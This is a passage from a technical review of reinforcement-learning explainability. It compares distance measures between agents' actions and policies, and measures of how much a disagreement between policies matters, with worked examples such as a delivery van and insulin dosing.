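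KL also depends on the order of the policies. It is 1.57 from the agent to the (0.99, 0.01) policy but 0.62 in the other direction. KL is very sensitive to small probabilities, too. If the second alternative steered left with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.01, total variation would rise only from 0.48 to 0.49, while KL from the agent would rise from 1.57 to 3.82. This sensitivity may be useful for checking whether a policy has ruled out an action, but it can make KL a misleading measure of how differently two policies usually act.

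Total variation, KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence do not depend on how far apart the actions themselves are. Suppose three policies choose speeds of 50, 51 and 90 km/h with certainty. Every pair has a total variation of 1, a KL divergence of infinity and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of $\log 2$, even though most people would say that the first two policies agree.

Wasserstein distance captures this. It treats one policy's probabilities as a pile of sand and finds the cheapest way to reshape it into the other's. Song, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods*, write it for a list of actions as

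$$W(p,q)=\min_{Q}\sum_{i,j}Q_{ij}\,d(a_i,a_j),$$

where $Q_{ij}$ is the probability moved from action $a_i$ to action $a_j$, and $d$ is the distance between those actions. The moves have to start from $p$ and end at $q$. The speeds of 50 and 51 km/h are now 1 apart, and 50 and 90 are 40 apart. A policy that chose 50 km/h four times out of five and 90 otherwise would be at a distance of $0.2\times 40=8$ from one that always chose 50.

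A drawback of Wasserstein distance is that someone has to choose $d$. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this is a modelling choice, and that changing it changes what counts as a good match. Song and colleagues give an example in which a player walks along a row of squares and can go left, go right or pick something up. They set the distance between left and right at 1 and all the others at 4. Moving half of a policy's probability from left to right then gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.5, and moving it from left to pick-up gives 2, while KL doesn't distinguish a shift to a near action from a shift to a far one. Their numbers make sense for training, since picking up ends the game and a step can be undone. But for someone who wants to know why the player went left, right is probably the most different action. If $d$ is 1 for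 every pair of different actions, Wasserstein distance is the same as total variation.

Policies for numerical actions often sample from a normal distribution. When two such distributions have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means are $\Delta$ apart, the KL divergence between them is $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. For example, if two policies have mean steering angles of 10° and 12°, their KL divergence is 0.5 when the standard deviation is 2° and 50 when it is 0.2°. The Wasserstein distance is 2° in both cases. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) show in *System Neural Diversity* that as the standard deviation shrinks to zero, KL divergence goes to infinity while Wasserstein distance approaches the difference between the means. Policies commonly become less random during training, so a rising KL divergence between two of them doesn't necessarily mean that their mean actions have moved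 apart.

Bettini and colleagues also favour Wasserstein distance because it is a metric in the mathematical sense. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so if one alternative lies within 2° of the agent's action and another within 3°, the two alternatives lie within 5° of each other.

Whole policies can be compared by adding up the distance between their actions over many states, collected by running the agents. An earlier measure has been criticised for using random states, on which the policies may never have trained. This matters for an explanation because a large average distance could come entirely from states that neither policy would ever meet.

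### Actions that differ in form but not in effect

In Minigrid, a standard set of grid-world tasks, an agent can turn, move forward, pick things up, drop them, open doors or do nothing. Picking up has no effect if there is no object in front of the agent. If the agent tries to pick something up in an empty corridor and an alternative policy does nothing, they have chosen different actions, but an observer would see the same thing happen. An explanation that listed this as a disagreement would waste the reader's time.

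One solution is to measure the distance between what the actions lead to. Zhong, Yang and Zhao (2023), in *No Prior Mask*, define it as the KL divergence between the next states:

$$M(s,a_i,a_j)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(s'\mid s,a_i)\,\|\,P(s'\mid s,a_j)\big),$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The distance is zero when the two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. It depends on the current state, so picking up can be the same as doing nothing in an empty corridor and different in front of a key.

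Predicting next states is hard when each state is an image, so Zhong and colleagues train an inverse model, a network that takes the states before and after a step and estimates which action came between them. If two actions have the same effect, those states don't show which one was taken. When the policy that collected the data tried all actions equally often, the distance reduces to the average of the logarithm of a ratio over the states that $a_i$ leads to. The ratio is the probability the network gives to $a_i$ divided by the probability it gives to $a_j$. For two actions with the same effect, the ratio is 1 and the distance is 0. If the network always gave $a_i$ a probability of 0.9 and $a_j$ one of 0.1, the distance would be $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

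The method needs no description of the actions, but it does need recorded steps that cover the states of interest. In the harder tasks, Zhong and colleagues had to reward the agent for curiosity to collect enough of these steps. In one test, they gave an agent up to 32 copies of the action "go right", and the learned distance between the copies was zero. In another, each action switched a set of motors on or off, with up to 256 possible combinations. Combinations that moved the agent in similar ways ended up close together.

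They also prove a bound on what is lost by treating similar actions as one. If the distance within each group is below $\varepsilon$ and rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, replacing every action in a group with a single representative changes the value of a state by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

The bound is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is very small. With $\gamma=0.9$, $r_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the bound is 28, although no state's value can exceed 10. Guaranteeing a change below 1 would require $\varepsilon$ to be about 0.00006. Zhong and colleagues recommend values from 0.05 to 0.5 because these worked in their experiments, which support the choice better than the bound does.

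Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier compared the effect of one action with the average effect of a whole policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)\,\|\,P(s'\mid s,\pi)\big).$$

They designed this measure to help agents explore, but it also suits policy comparison well if $a$ is the alternative's action and $\pi$ is the original agent's policy. In a deterministic environment, it equals minus the logarithm of the total probability that the agent gives to actions with the same result as $a$. Suppose an agent has three identical "go right" buttons and presses each with probability 0.2, while an alternative always presses the third. The total variation distance between them is large, at 0.8. The distance by effect is $-\log 0.6$, or about 0.51, because the agent goes right 60 per cent of the time. If the agent always went right,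 this distance would be zero whichever buttons it pressed.

Baram and colleagues also estimate the measure with an inverse model. Their definitions require the policy to give every action a nonzero probability, which a deterministic agent does not do. To apply the measure to such an agent, a researcher would have to include some random actions when collecting the data.

Another approach is to learn an embedding, which gives each action a position in a space where similar actions lie close together. The distance between two actions is then the ordinary distance between their positions. What "similar" means depends on the training:

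- *Learning Action-Transferable Policy with Action Embedding* (2019) trains the positions to predict the next state, so actions with similar effects end up near each other.
- *Breaking the Grid* (2026) describes a method by Chandak and colleagues that trains them to identify the action from the states before and after it. In its experiments this used up to 600,000 recorded steps from a policy that acted at random.
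- *The Natural Language of Actions* (2019) learns from demonstrations, and places actions close together when demonstrators use them in similar contexts.

The last of these methods, which is based on context, can be a poor guide for explanations. Drivers brake and swerve in much the same situations, so it might place the two actions close together, even though a passenger would easily tell them apart. Embeddings like these also give each action a single position, so the distance between two actions is the same in every state. They could not treat picking up as equivalent to doing nothing in an empty corridor but different from it elsewhere. They are more practical in tasks with thousands of actions, where estimating a separate distance for every pair in every state would be infeasible.

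A more general weakness of measuring effects over one step is that some effects take longer. Insulin changes blood glucose slowly, so three minutes after a small dose and a large one, the readings may be nearly the same. The measure would then treat the doses as equivalent unless the state also recorded how much insulin was still active. Looking several steps ahead would help, but the result would then depend on what the policy does in the meantime. Two actions can also reach the same state but earn different rewards, for example if one uses more fuel. Zhong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that rewards depend only on states. Even when two actions have different effects, the difference may matter little for reward, so its importance has to be assessed separately.

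### Distances between whole sequences

An explanation sometimes has to compare two runs, for instance the treatment a patient received and a treatment that might have worked better. The same-or-different test extends to this case by counting the steps at which the actions differ. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez use this count for the limit in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*:

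$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}[a_t\neq a'_t]\le k,$$

where $a_t$ are the recorded actions, $a'_t$ the alternative ones, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when they differ.

The count itself is easy, but the outcome of a sequence that nobody tried is not. Ordinary transition probabilities describe what happens to patients in general, whereas the question concerns this patient, with the luck this patient had. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore need a causal model. In theirs, the next state is the one with the highest score, and the score adds random noise to the logarithm of the state's probability:

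$$s_{t+1}=\arg\max_{s'}\left[\log P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)+U_{t,s'}\right].$$

The program draws 1,000 sets of noise values consistent with what actually happened. It then keeps the noise fixed, changes the action and computes which state results. A backward search from the last step finds the best sequence of actions. In each state, it compares keeping the recorded action with switching to the best alternative, which uses one of the $k$ allowed changes.

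The method was tested on records of 73 people who each attended between 10 and 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was one of 11 themes for the session. Changing the themes of up to three sessions improved most patients' expected outcomes only modestly, and by more than 3 per cent for about 20 per cent of patients. For one patient, whose expected outcome improved by 9.5 per cent, the method replaced some sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on behavioural activation, particularly around the tenth session, when the patient had begun to get worse. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because restructuring is very hard for patients with severe symptoms.

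One endorsement is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers say that the explanations depend crucially on the causal model, and the data can't show whether that model is right. Therapists also choose themes for reasons that a five-level score does not record, which could make a theme look better or worse than it is. A follow-up, *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (2023), keeps the same count but allows states with continuous values.

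The differences between two policies can be counted in more than one way. If an agent passes the same junction ten times and the alternative policy turns the other way each time, the sequences differ in ten actions, but the policies differ in one decision. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) compares such counts for strategies in games and shows that they can lead to different explanations of the same event. In one of its examples, a simple count over all positions identifies a single position as the cause, while two other distances identify a pair of positions.

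Counting does not work for insulin doses, where almost every dose would differ slightly. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng add up relative changes instead:

$$D=\sum_{t}\frac{|a_t-a'_t|}{|a_t|+\delta}.$$

The small positive number $\delta$ prevents division by zero. Raising a dose from 0.02 to 0.03 units adds about 0.5 to the distance, while raising one from 1.00 to 1.01 adds about 0.01. This seems right for doses, because a change of 0.01 units matters more when the dose is small.

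The better insulin sequence in the glucose example had a distance of 1.13 from the recorded one. That number alone could mean that one dose slightly more than doubled or that 20 doses each changed by about 6 per cent. *ACTER* (2024), a method that looks for action sequences that would have avoided a failure, separately measures how similar the sequences are and how many actions changed. Separate measures seem preferable when a person has to carry out the changes.

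The formula also works poorly when the recorded action is near zero, because the distance then depends heavily on $\delta$. If the recorded dose was zero and the alternative was 0.03, the distance is $0.03/\delta$, which is 3 for $\delta=0.01$ and 30 for $\delta=0.001$. This would be a serious problem for steering, since the steering angle is close to zero most of the time. The measure also isn't symmetric, since the distance from 1 unit to 2 is 1 but the distance from 2 units to 1 is a half.

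Dong and colleagues tested their method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes and on Lunar Lander, applying the distance as a penalty at the end of each run. Every run lasted 20 steps, and the test sets contained 18 runs for diabetes and 12 for the lander. They compared three versions of the method with rerunning the original policy. One version could change any action, while the other two had to follow a set policy in certain states, either the original policy or a fixed rule.

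In Lunar Lander with one gravity setting, the free version found a higher-scoring sequence for 81 per cent of the test runs, compared with 61 per cent for rerunning the original policy. With three gravity settings, the free version did so for 82 per cent and rerunning for 50 per cent. The fixed rule, which kept the engines off whenever sideways speed was low, found a higher-scoring sequence for 31 per cent of runs with one gravity setting and 42 per cent with three.

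A second test takes distance into account. A sequence passes if its gain in reward, as a multiple of the gain from the best rerun, is larger than its distance as a multiple of the rerun's distance. For example, twice the gain for one and a half times the distance would pass. The percentages cover the runs for which there was a valid comparison:

| Version | Lander, one gravity setting | Lander, three settings | Diabetes, one patient | Diabetes, three patients |
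|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to change any action | 38 | 94 | 67 | 86 |
| Original policy in certain states | 36 | 72 | 0 | 41 |
| Fixed rule in certain states | 32 | 63 | 52 | 65 |

With one gravity setting, even the free version beat a lucky rerun on the trade-off between distance and reward in only 38 per cent of cases. The results with several settings are much stronger, but a dozen or so test runs is a small basis for either conclusion.

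Both sequence measures compare the actions at each step, even though the two runs are usually in different states after the first change. If the original car changes lane at step 3 and the alternative does so at step 4, the count is two differences. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* avoids this by matching each moment in one run with the most similar moment in the other, whenever it occurs. The comparison then ignores the order of events, so a car that brakes before a bend could look much like one that brakes after it.

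| Measure | Type of action | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | Named actions | Only the two actions | Small and large differences count the same |
| Scaled Euclidean distance | Numbers | A range for each component and a correction for headings | Another choice of range can reverse the order |
| Total variation | Probabilities | Both policies' probabilities | 50 km/h is as far from 51 as from 90 |
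| KL divergence | Probabilities | Both policies' probabilities and a choice of direction | Infinite if the second policy rules out an action the first might take |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Probabilities | Both policies' probabilities | Stuck at its maximum when the policies share no actions |
| Wasserstein distance | Probabilities | A distance between individual actions | A badly chosen distance gives a misleading result |
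| Distance by next state | Named actions | Recorded steps and an inverse model | Misses delayed effects and the cost of the action itself |
| Learned embedding | Named actions, especially long lists | Many recorded steps or demonstrations | One distance for all states |
| Number of changed actions | Sequences of named actions | Matching time steps, and a causal model to predict outcomes | The same manoeuvre one step later counts as two changes |
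| Sum of relative changes | Sequences of numbers | A meaningful zero and a value for $\delta$ | Very large when the original action is near zero |

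## Measuring how much a disagreement matters

The distance between two policies' actions does not measure how much the choice between them matters. For example, a driving agent alone on a motorway might hold its speed at 110 km/h where an alternative policy would slow to 100. The actions are quite far apart, but the choice hardly matters. If the agent is later behind another car that stops suddenly, it might brake with full force where the alternative would use nine-tenths of it. These actions are close together, but the difference could decide whether the cars collide.

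How much a disagreement matters depends on what happens after the actions, which the distance between them doesn't measure. To measure importance, we have to estimate the reward that follows each action. We also have to decide how long the alternative policy stays in control and whether rarely visited states should count for less. These decisions can change which states rank as most important.

### Gaps in one agent's Q-values

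The simplest measures need only the original agent. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, call a state important if its best and worst actions have very different Q-values:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\min_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

They give the example of a driver choosing a turn in a city. If taking the next turn instead would lead to a similar arrival time, the choice is unimportant. Choosing when to leave a motorway matters more, because missing the exit can cause a long delay.

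Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average Q-value instead of the lowest. A state is critical if the difference exceeds a chosen threshold $t$:

$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\bar Q^\pi(s)>t,$$

where $\bar Q^\pi(s)$ is the plain average of the Q-values of all the actions open to the agent. For the car that braked in the city street, the Q-values were 8.1 for braking, 8.01 for steering left and −9.8 for carrying on. The gap between best and worst is 17.9, and the gap between best and average is 6.0.

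Both formulas implicitly compare the agent with another policy. If the agent always takes its best action, the HIGHLIGHTS gap is the expected return lost by letting an adversary choose one action, and the critical-state gap is the expected return lost by choosing one action at random. Few people who ask about a car's braking have either comparison in mind. Both gaps also depend on which actions are available. If the car could also reverse into traffic, with a Q-value of −100, the HIGHLIGHTS gap would rise from 17.9 to 108.1 and the critical-state gap from 6.0 to 31.5, although no sensible policy would reverse there. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the HIGHLIGHTS gap may make little sense when there are many possible actions, since agents never consider the worst one.

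Huang and colleagues also offer a definition that doesn't use Q-values, in which a state is critical if the entropy of the agent's action probabilities is low, meaning that the agent strongly prefers a few actions. This requires an agent that was rewarded in training for acting as randomly as it could while still doing its task well. An ordinary agent may become almost deterministic, which makes every state look critical. Even for agents trained the right way, the researchers found Q-values more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy without changing its behaviour. For instance, if the environment caps steering at 30°, a policy can spread its probability over commands of 35°, 40° and 50° and still turn the wheel by the same amount.

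Some evidence suggests that these gaps can be used to find moments worth watching. HIGHLIGHTS ran 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept clips of the five most important moments, with at least 50 states between them. Amir and Amir asked 40 people to choose the better of two agents after watching clips of both. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with these clips as with random ones, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In a second experiment with 48 people, a version that avoided similar clips raised the odds about fourfold on the hardest pair of agents. People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy.

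Huang and colleagues studied 72 people, showing some a few critical states from the game Pong and telling the others only that the policy won 95 per cent of the time. People trusted the policy significantly less when it took a wrong action in a critical state. They did not trust it significantly less when a critical state was missing from the set or when the set included an unimportant state. Almost half of those who saw only correct actions still chose to take control in similar states. The researchers assembled these sets by hand, so the experiment tested how people react to critical states, not how well the formula finds them.

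Neither measure is designed for comparing two policies. Two good Ms. Pac-Man agents will both treat a nearby ghost as important and run from it, so their highlights may look the same. Amir and Amir suggest that someone comparing agents might learn more from states where the agents act differently.

A weak agent can also misjudge which states are important. If it hasn't learned that red lights matter, its Q-values will show no gap between actions at a red light. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, avoid this by using a model of the environment instead of the agent's Q-values. For each action, they calculate the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve afterwards, and they rank states by the largest difference in this probability between two actions. If braking allows a probability of 0.99 and carrying on allows 0.80, the state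 scores 0.19.

Their program then checks what the agent does in the highest-ranked states, fixes those actions in the model and recalculates the ranking. If the agent makes a dangerous choice in a state, the states that lead to it move up the ranking, because the agent can no longer recover after entering them. The method can prove that a policy is safe without testing it in every state, but it needs a complete model with a finite number of states, and a city street can't be modeled that way.

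### One step, or a permanent switch

Given an explicit alternative policy $\mu$, we can compare the agent with $\mu$ instead of with a saboteur or a random choice. Lee gives three ways to measure how important a state $s$ is when both policies are deterministic.

The Q-difference is the cost of a one-step deviation. The alternative chooses one action in $s$, and the original policy takes over again:

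$$\left|Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))-Q^\pi(s,\mu(s))\right|.$$

The value difference is the cost of a permanent switch, in which the alternative stays in control from $s$ onward:

$$\left|V^\pi(s)-V^\mu(s)\right|.$$

Lee objects that both measures start the clock in $s$ and ignore whether the agent is likely to get there. Impact, the measure Lee proposes, starts where the agent normally starts. The agent follows its own policy until it first reaches $s$, then switches permanently to the alternative. Impact is the return this loses compared with never switching. The two runs earn the same before they reach $s$, so those rewards cancel, and what remains is

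$$I_{\pi,\mu}(s)=f_\pi(s)\left[V^\pi(s)-V^\mu(s)\right].$$

Without discounting, $f_\pi(s)$ is the probability that the original agent ever reaches $s$. With discounting, it is the average of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the step of the first arrival and a run that never arrives counts as zero. Unlike visit frequency, $f_\pi(s)$ doesn't include later visits to $s$.

Lee calculates impact by splitting the agent's visit frequencies into those before and after it reaches $s$. This requires the environment's transition probabilities and a separate calculation for each candidate state. Lee's version works only with a finite number of states, though sampling might extend it. In a simulator, one could run the agent until it reaches $s$, save the state and run both policies from there many times. Assessing a state that the agent reaches once in 10,000 runs would take a lot of computing. Where values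 are hard to estimate, researchers can instead judge importance by how much the last states of two rollouts differ.

The first two formulas take absolute values, which hides whether the alternative loses or gains reward. It is better to keep the sign and remove it only for ranking.

A small example shows how far these measures can differ. A delivery van earns up to 10 points per trip, without discounting. It starts at a depot, $S_0$, where the agent leaves by the north gate and the alternative policy leaves by the south gate. Either gate leads to place A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.01 and C with probability 0.49.

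- A is a main road. The agent earns 10 and the alternative, which delivers late, earns 8.
- B is an icy bridge. The agent earns 10 and the alternative crashes and earns 0.
- C is a junction. The agent goes straight on and earns 10. The alternative turns into a side street, C′, where it gets stuck and earns 4. If the agent took over in C′, it would earn 9.

Under the original policy, the trip is worth 10 points. Under the alternative, it is worth $0.5\times 8+0.01\times 0+0.49\times 4=5.96$.

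| Measure | $S_0$ | A | B | C | C′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-difference | 0 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Value difference | 4.04 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Impact | 4.04 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.94 | 0 |

The Q-difference and the value difference are both largest on the icy bridge, because nothing else loses the van 10 points. Both are the right measures for someone already on the bridge who wants to know whether the choice of action matters. But the van crosses the bridge on only one trip in a hundred, so the bridge's impact is 0.1.

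Impact is largest at the depot, which is strange if impact is meant to show which decision mattered, because the choice of gate there makes no difference. The depot scores 4.04 because a permanent switch there includes everything the alternative policy does later, such as the late deliveries, the crashes and the wrong turns. It would score 4.04 even if both policies used the same gate. The three places the van can go next have impacts of 1, 0.1 and 2.94, which also add up to 4.04, so adding the impacts of all five states would count the same losses twice.

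The value difference has the same problem. It is 6 at the junction, but the turn accounts for only 1 of those points, and the other 5 come from what the alternative does in the side street. The side street has an impact of zero because the original agent never goes there.

Lee tested the measures on a four-by-three grid. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, entering the lava square lost 1, and any other step lost 0.04. Each move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and slipped to each side 10 per cent of the time. The original policy was the one Lee computed as optimal, and the alternative took the shortest path to the goal.

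The Q-difference was largest (0.066) at square (2, 1), beside the lava. The original policy moves left there, away from the lava, while the alternative moves up and risks slipping into it. Impact was largest (0.029) at (1, 0), a square next to the start that the agent can slip into on its first move. The original policy then turns back towards the safe route, while the alternative heads along the side with the lava.

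Lee concludes that impact is a much better measure of how changing policies affects the result. That seems right for a permanent change of policy, but not for explaining a single action. The grid result also depends on how Lee treated the start. Lee's map shows zero impact there, apparently because the calculation left the start out, but a policy that switches at the start can still slip into (1, 0) and lose reward. If the start had been included, it might have come first, as the depot does.

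### Where the lost reward comes from

Visit frequency and one-step deviations can be combined without counting anything twice. The identity that Schulman and colleagues took from Kakade and Langford does this, and researchers usually call it the performance difference lemma. For deterministic policies it becomes

$$J(\mu)-J(\pi)=\sum_s \rho_\mu(s)\,A^\pi(s,\mu(s)).$$

Each term is the number of times the alternative visits a state, discounted if necessary, multiplied by the gain or loss from a one-step deviation to its action there. The terms add up to the difference in return, which for the van is $5.96-10=-4.04$.

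The lemma also works the other way round. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a version that combines one policy's visits with the other policy's Q-values. With the original agent's visits and the alternative's Q-values, it reads

$$J(\mu)-J(\pi)=\sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\left[Q^\mu(s,\mu(s))-Q^\mu(s,\pi(s))\right].$$

| State | Alternative's visits, original agent's Q-values | Original agent's visits, alternative's Q-values |
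|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ | 0 | 0 |
| A | −1 | −1 |
| B | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | −0.49 | −2.94 |
| C′ | −2.45 | 0 |
| Total | −4.04 | −4.04 |

Both versions correctly assign zero to the depot and very little to the bridge, but they differ on the wrong turn. With the original agent's Q-values, turning into the side street loses only 1 point, because those values are calculated as if the original agent takes over and recovers. Most of the loss is then assigned to C′, where the alternative fails to recover. With the alternative's Q-values, the turn loses the full 6 points, because the alternative is sure to get stuck.

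Neither version is more correct. Suppose an engineer can make the alternative copy the agent in just one place. Correcting its turn at C would gain 2.94 points per trip on average, and correcting its action in C′ would gain 2.45. The engineer can't add these gains together, because a van that never turns into the side street never has to get out of it.

The two versions also require different value estimates. One needs the original agent's Q-values in every state the alternative visits, including places like C′ that the agent has never seen, and Lee's tests suggest that a network's estimates can be poor in unfamiliar states. The other needs the alternative's Q-values only in states the original agent visits, but an alternative such as a model of human drivers may have no Q-values, so someone would have to estimate them with rollouts.

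The lemma is also better than impact for finding small losses that recur. If the alternative loses 0.02 points each time it passes through a state, and does so 200 times per trip, the state accounts for 4 points even though its Q-difference is only 0.02. However, terms with opposite signs cancel in the total. An alternative that gains 3 points on one road and loses 3 on another has the same return as the agent, so the individual terms are worth looking at even when the total is zero.

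### Replacing decisions at random

Many agents don't provide usable Q-values, and accurate rollouts from every state would take too long. Pouget and colleagues need only the ability to run the agent and override some of its actions. Their method works as follows:

1. When a run first reaches a state, the program replaces the agent's decision there with the default action with a fixed probability. This was 0.2 in the maze game MiniGrid and in Atari games, and 0.4 in CartPole.
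2. The program sticks to that choice whenever the same run returns to the state.
3. At the end, it marks the run as a pass or a fail. In CartPole, a run passes if it lasts the full 200 steps.
4. After many runs, it counts how often runs passed and failed when they kept the agent's decision in a given state, and how often when they replaced it. Runs that never reached the state don't count.

The researchers used 5,000 runs each for CartPole and MiniGrid. In CartPole and the Atari games, they also treated similar states as one, for example by rounding the pole's angle or shrinking the screen to 18 by 14 pixels. Otherwise, two runs would hardly ever reach the same state.

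To turn the counts into a ranking, they borrow a technique for finding bugs in software. A line of code is suspicious if tests that execute it tend to fail and tests that skip it tend to pass. One of the standard scores is the Ochiai score:

$$\frac{a_{ef}}{\sqrt{(a_{ef}+a_{nf})(a_{ef}+a_{ep})}}.$$

In software, $a_{ef}$ is the number of tests that executed the line and failed, $a_{nf}$ the number that skipped it and failed, and $a_{ep}$ the number that executed it and passed. For policies, Pouget and colleagues let "executed" mean that the run kept the agent's decision. If "failed" still means a failed run, the score is high where keeping the agent's decision goes with failure, but a ranking of important decisions needs the opposite. Swapping passes and failures fixes this, though the paper doesn't mention the swap. Letting "executed" mean that the run replaced the decision would also fix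 it.

The difference is easy to see with invented counts for three places in a maze, each reached by 100 runs:

| | Corner | Corridor | Last stretch before the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the decision: passed / failed | 60 / 20 | 48 / 32 | 76 / 4 |
| Replaced it: passed / failed | 2 / 18 | 12 / 8 | 19 / 1 |
| Fall in pass rate after replacement | 65 points | 0 | 0 |
| Ochiai, read literally | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
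| Ochiai, passes in place of failures | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Ochiai, "executed" means replaced | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

Only the decision at the corner matters, but the score as written ranks the corridor above it. Using passes in place of failures corrects that, but then the last stretch ranks slightly above the corner, because runs that get that far nearly always pass. Counting replacements avoids this problem here, and so does taking the plain difference in pass rates, which is also easier to interpret. Because the program chooses at random which decisions to replace, that difference estimates the effect of the decision itself, at least for an agent that already has some of its other decisions replaced.

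Pouget and colleagues check their rankings with pruned policies, which keep the agent's decisions in the highest-ranked states and use the default action everywhere else. If the ranking is good, keeping the agent's decisions in a few states should recover most of the agent's score. They try four scoring formulas, including Ochiai, and report the best result at each point, which probably biases the comparison with a random ranking in the method's favor.

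The results for recovering 90 per cent of the original performance, with "repeat the previous action" as the default, vary a lot between games:

| Game | States that keep the agent's decision (%) | Same, random ranking (%) | Steps that use the agent's decision (%) | Same, random ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 10 | 100 | 54 | 99 |
| Pong | 21 | 79 | 42 | 78 |
| CartPole | 31 | 65 | 22 | 69 |
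| MiniGrid | 49 | 99 | 76 | 98 |
| Atlantis | 50 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Riverraid | 95 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

In Breakout, the pruned policy uses the default action in 90 per cent of states, but it seldom visits most of those states and still follows the agent on more than half of its steps. In Atlantis, the default covers half of the states but only 1 per cent of the steps, so the pruned policy is hardly any simpler in practice. CartPole is the most convincing case, because the agent's own decisions were necessary on fewer than a quarter of the steps and repeating the previous push was enough on the rest.

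In six of the 23 Atari games, the pruned policies never recovered 90 per cent, partly because they use the default in any state the ranking has not covered. In Boxing, 75 per cent of the states visited were new, so the pruned policy mostly repeated its previous action. These failures reflect the number of runs and the way states were grouped more than whether the agent's decisions matter.

The CartPole ranking also shows why visit frequency alone is a poor measure of importance. The pole spends most of its time near the centre, but the agent's decisions matter most when the pole is close to falling.

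McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replace the counts and scores with a direct estimate of what a decision contributes. They compare the expected return from the start when the agent takes its own action $a$ at step $t$ with the return when it takes a random action $a'$ at that step. In both cases it follows its own policy at every other step:

$$C(s,a)=V_{\pi,a_t=a}(s_0)-\mathbb{E}_{a'}\left[V_{\pi,a_t=a'}(s_0)\right].$$

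This is a one-step deviation with random choice as the alternative policy. The result no longer depends on where someone sets the line between passing and failing, and it is in units of reward, which makes it easier to explain than an Ochiai score. On 20 MiniGrid mazes with lava, pruned policies based on this ranking did about as well as those based on the older scores. McNamee and Chockler describe the work as preliminary and don't claim an overall improvement in performance.

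One-step deviations can miss decisions that matter only in combination, a weakness that random replacement partly avoids. If a car has two chances to brake before a wall and either is enough, replacing one decision doesn't change the outcome, because the agent brakes at the other chance. Both decisions therefore get a score of zero. A method that replaces each decision with probability 0.2 will replace both in 4 per cent of runs. Those runs end in a crash, which the method attributes partly to each state.

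In *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, Levin and Chockler (2023) argue that a single state is rarely very important on its own, especially in complex environments. Their method groups states that tend to appear together in successful runs that kept the agent's decisions in those states, or in failed runs that replaced them. It then ranks each group by the reward a policy earns when it follows the agent only in that group. In the Atari game Krull, one version of this method beat the older scores and a ranking by visit frequency. In Bowling, it beat the older scores but roughly matched visit frequency on the share of steps that used the agent's decisions. These games were among those that suited the method best, and the researchers recommend trying several rankings. Groups are also harder to explain to a user, who may have asked about only one action.

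### What a small distance guarantees

Although distance is not importance, a small enough distance does limit how much importance there can be. The bound comes from writing the performance difference lemma with the gap between the policies' action probabilities, as *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) does. With the visit frequencies used here, and with Q-values in place of advantages, it becomes

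$$J(\mu)-J(\pi)=\sum_s\rho_\mu(s)\sum_a\left[\mu(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\right]Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Using Q-values makes no difference, because $V^\pi(s)$ is the same for every action and the gaps in probability add up to zero.

Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation between the two policies in any state, and $w$ the largest gap between the best and worst Q-values in any state. Changing from $\pi$ to $\mu$ moves at most $\delta$ of the probability from some actions to others, and each unit of probability moved changes the expected reward by at most $w$. The inner sum therefore lies between $-\delta w$ and $\delta w$. The visit frequencies add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

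$$\left|J(\mu)-J(\pi)\right|\le\frac{\delta\,w}{1-\gamma}.$$

The gap $w$ is the largest value the HIGHLIGHTS measure takes in any state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, Q-values lie between 0 and 10, so $w$ is at most 10. Two policies whose total variation never exceeds 0.001 then differ by at most 0.1 in return. At 0.01 the limit is 1 point, and at 0.1 it is 10 points, which is uninformative because returns can't exceed 10 anyway. The bound is much more useful when $w$ is known to be small. If the Q-values of the best and worst actions never differ by more than 0.5, a total variation of 0.1 can change the return by at most 0.5.

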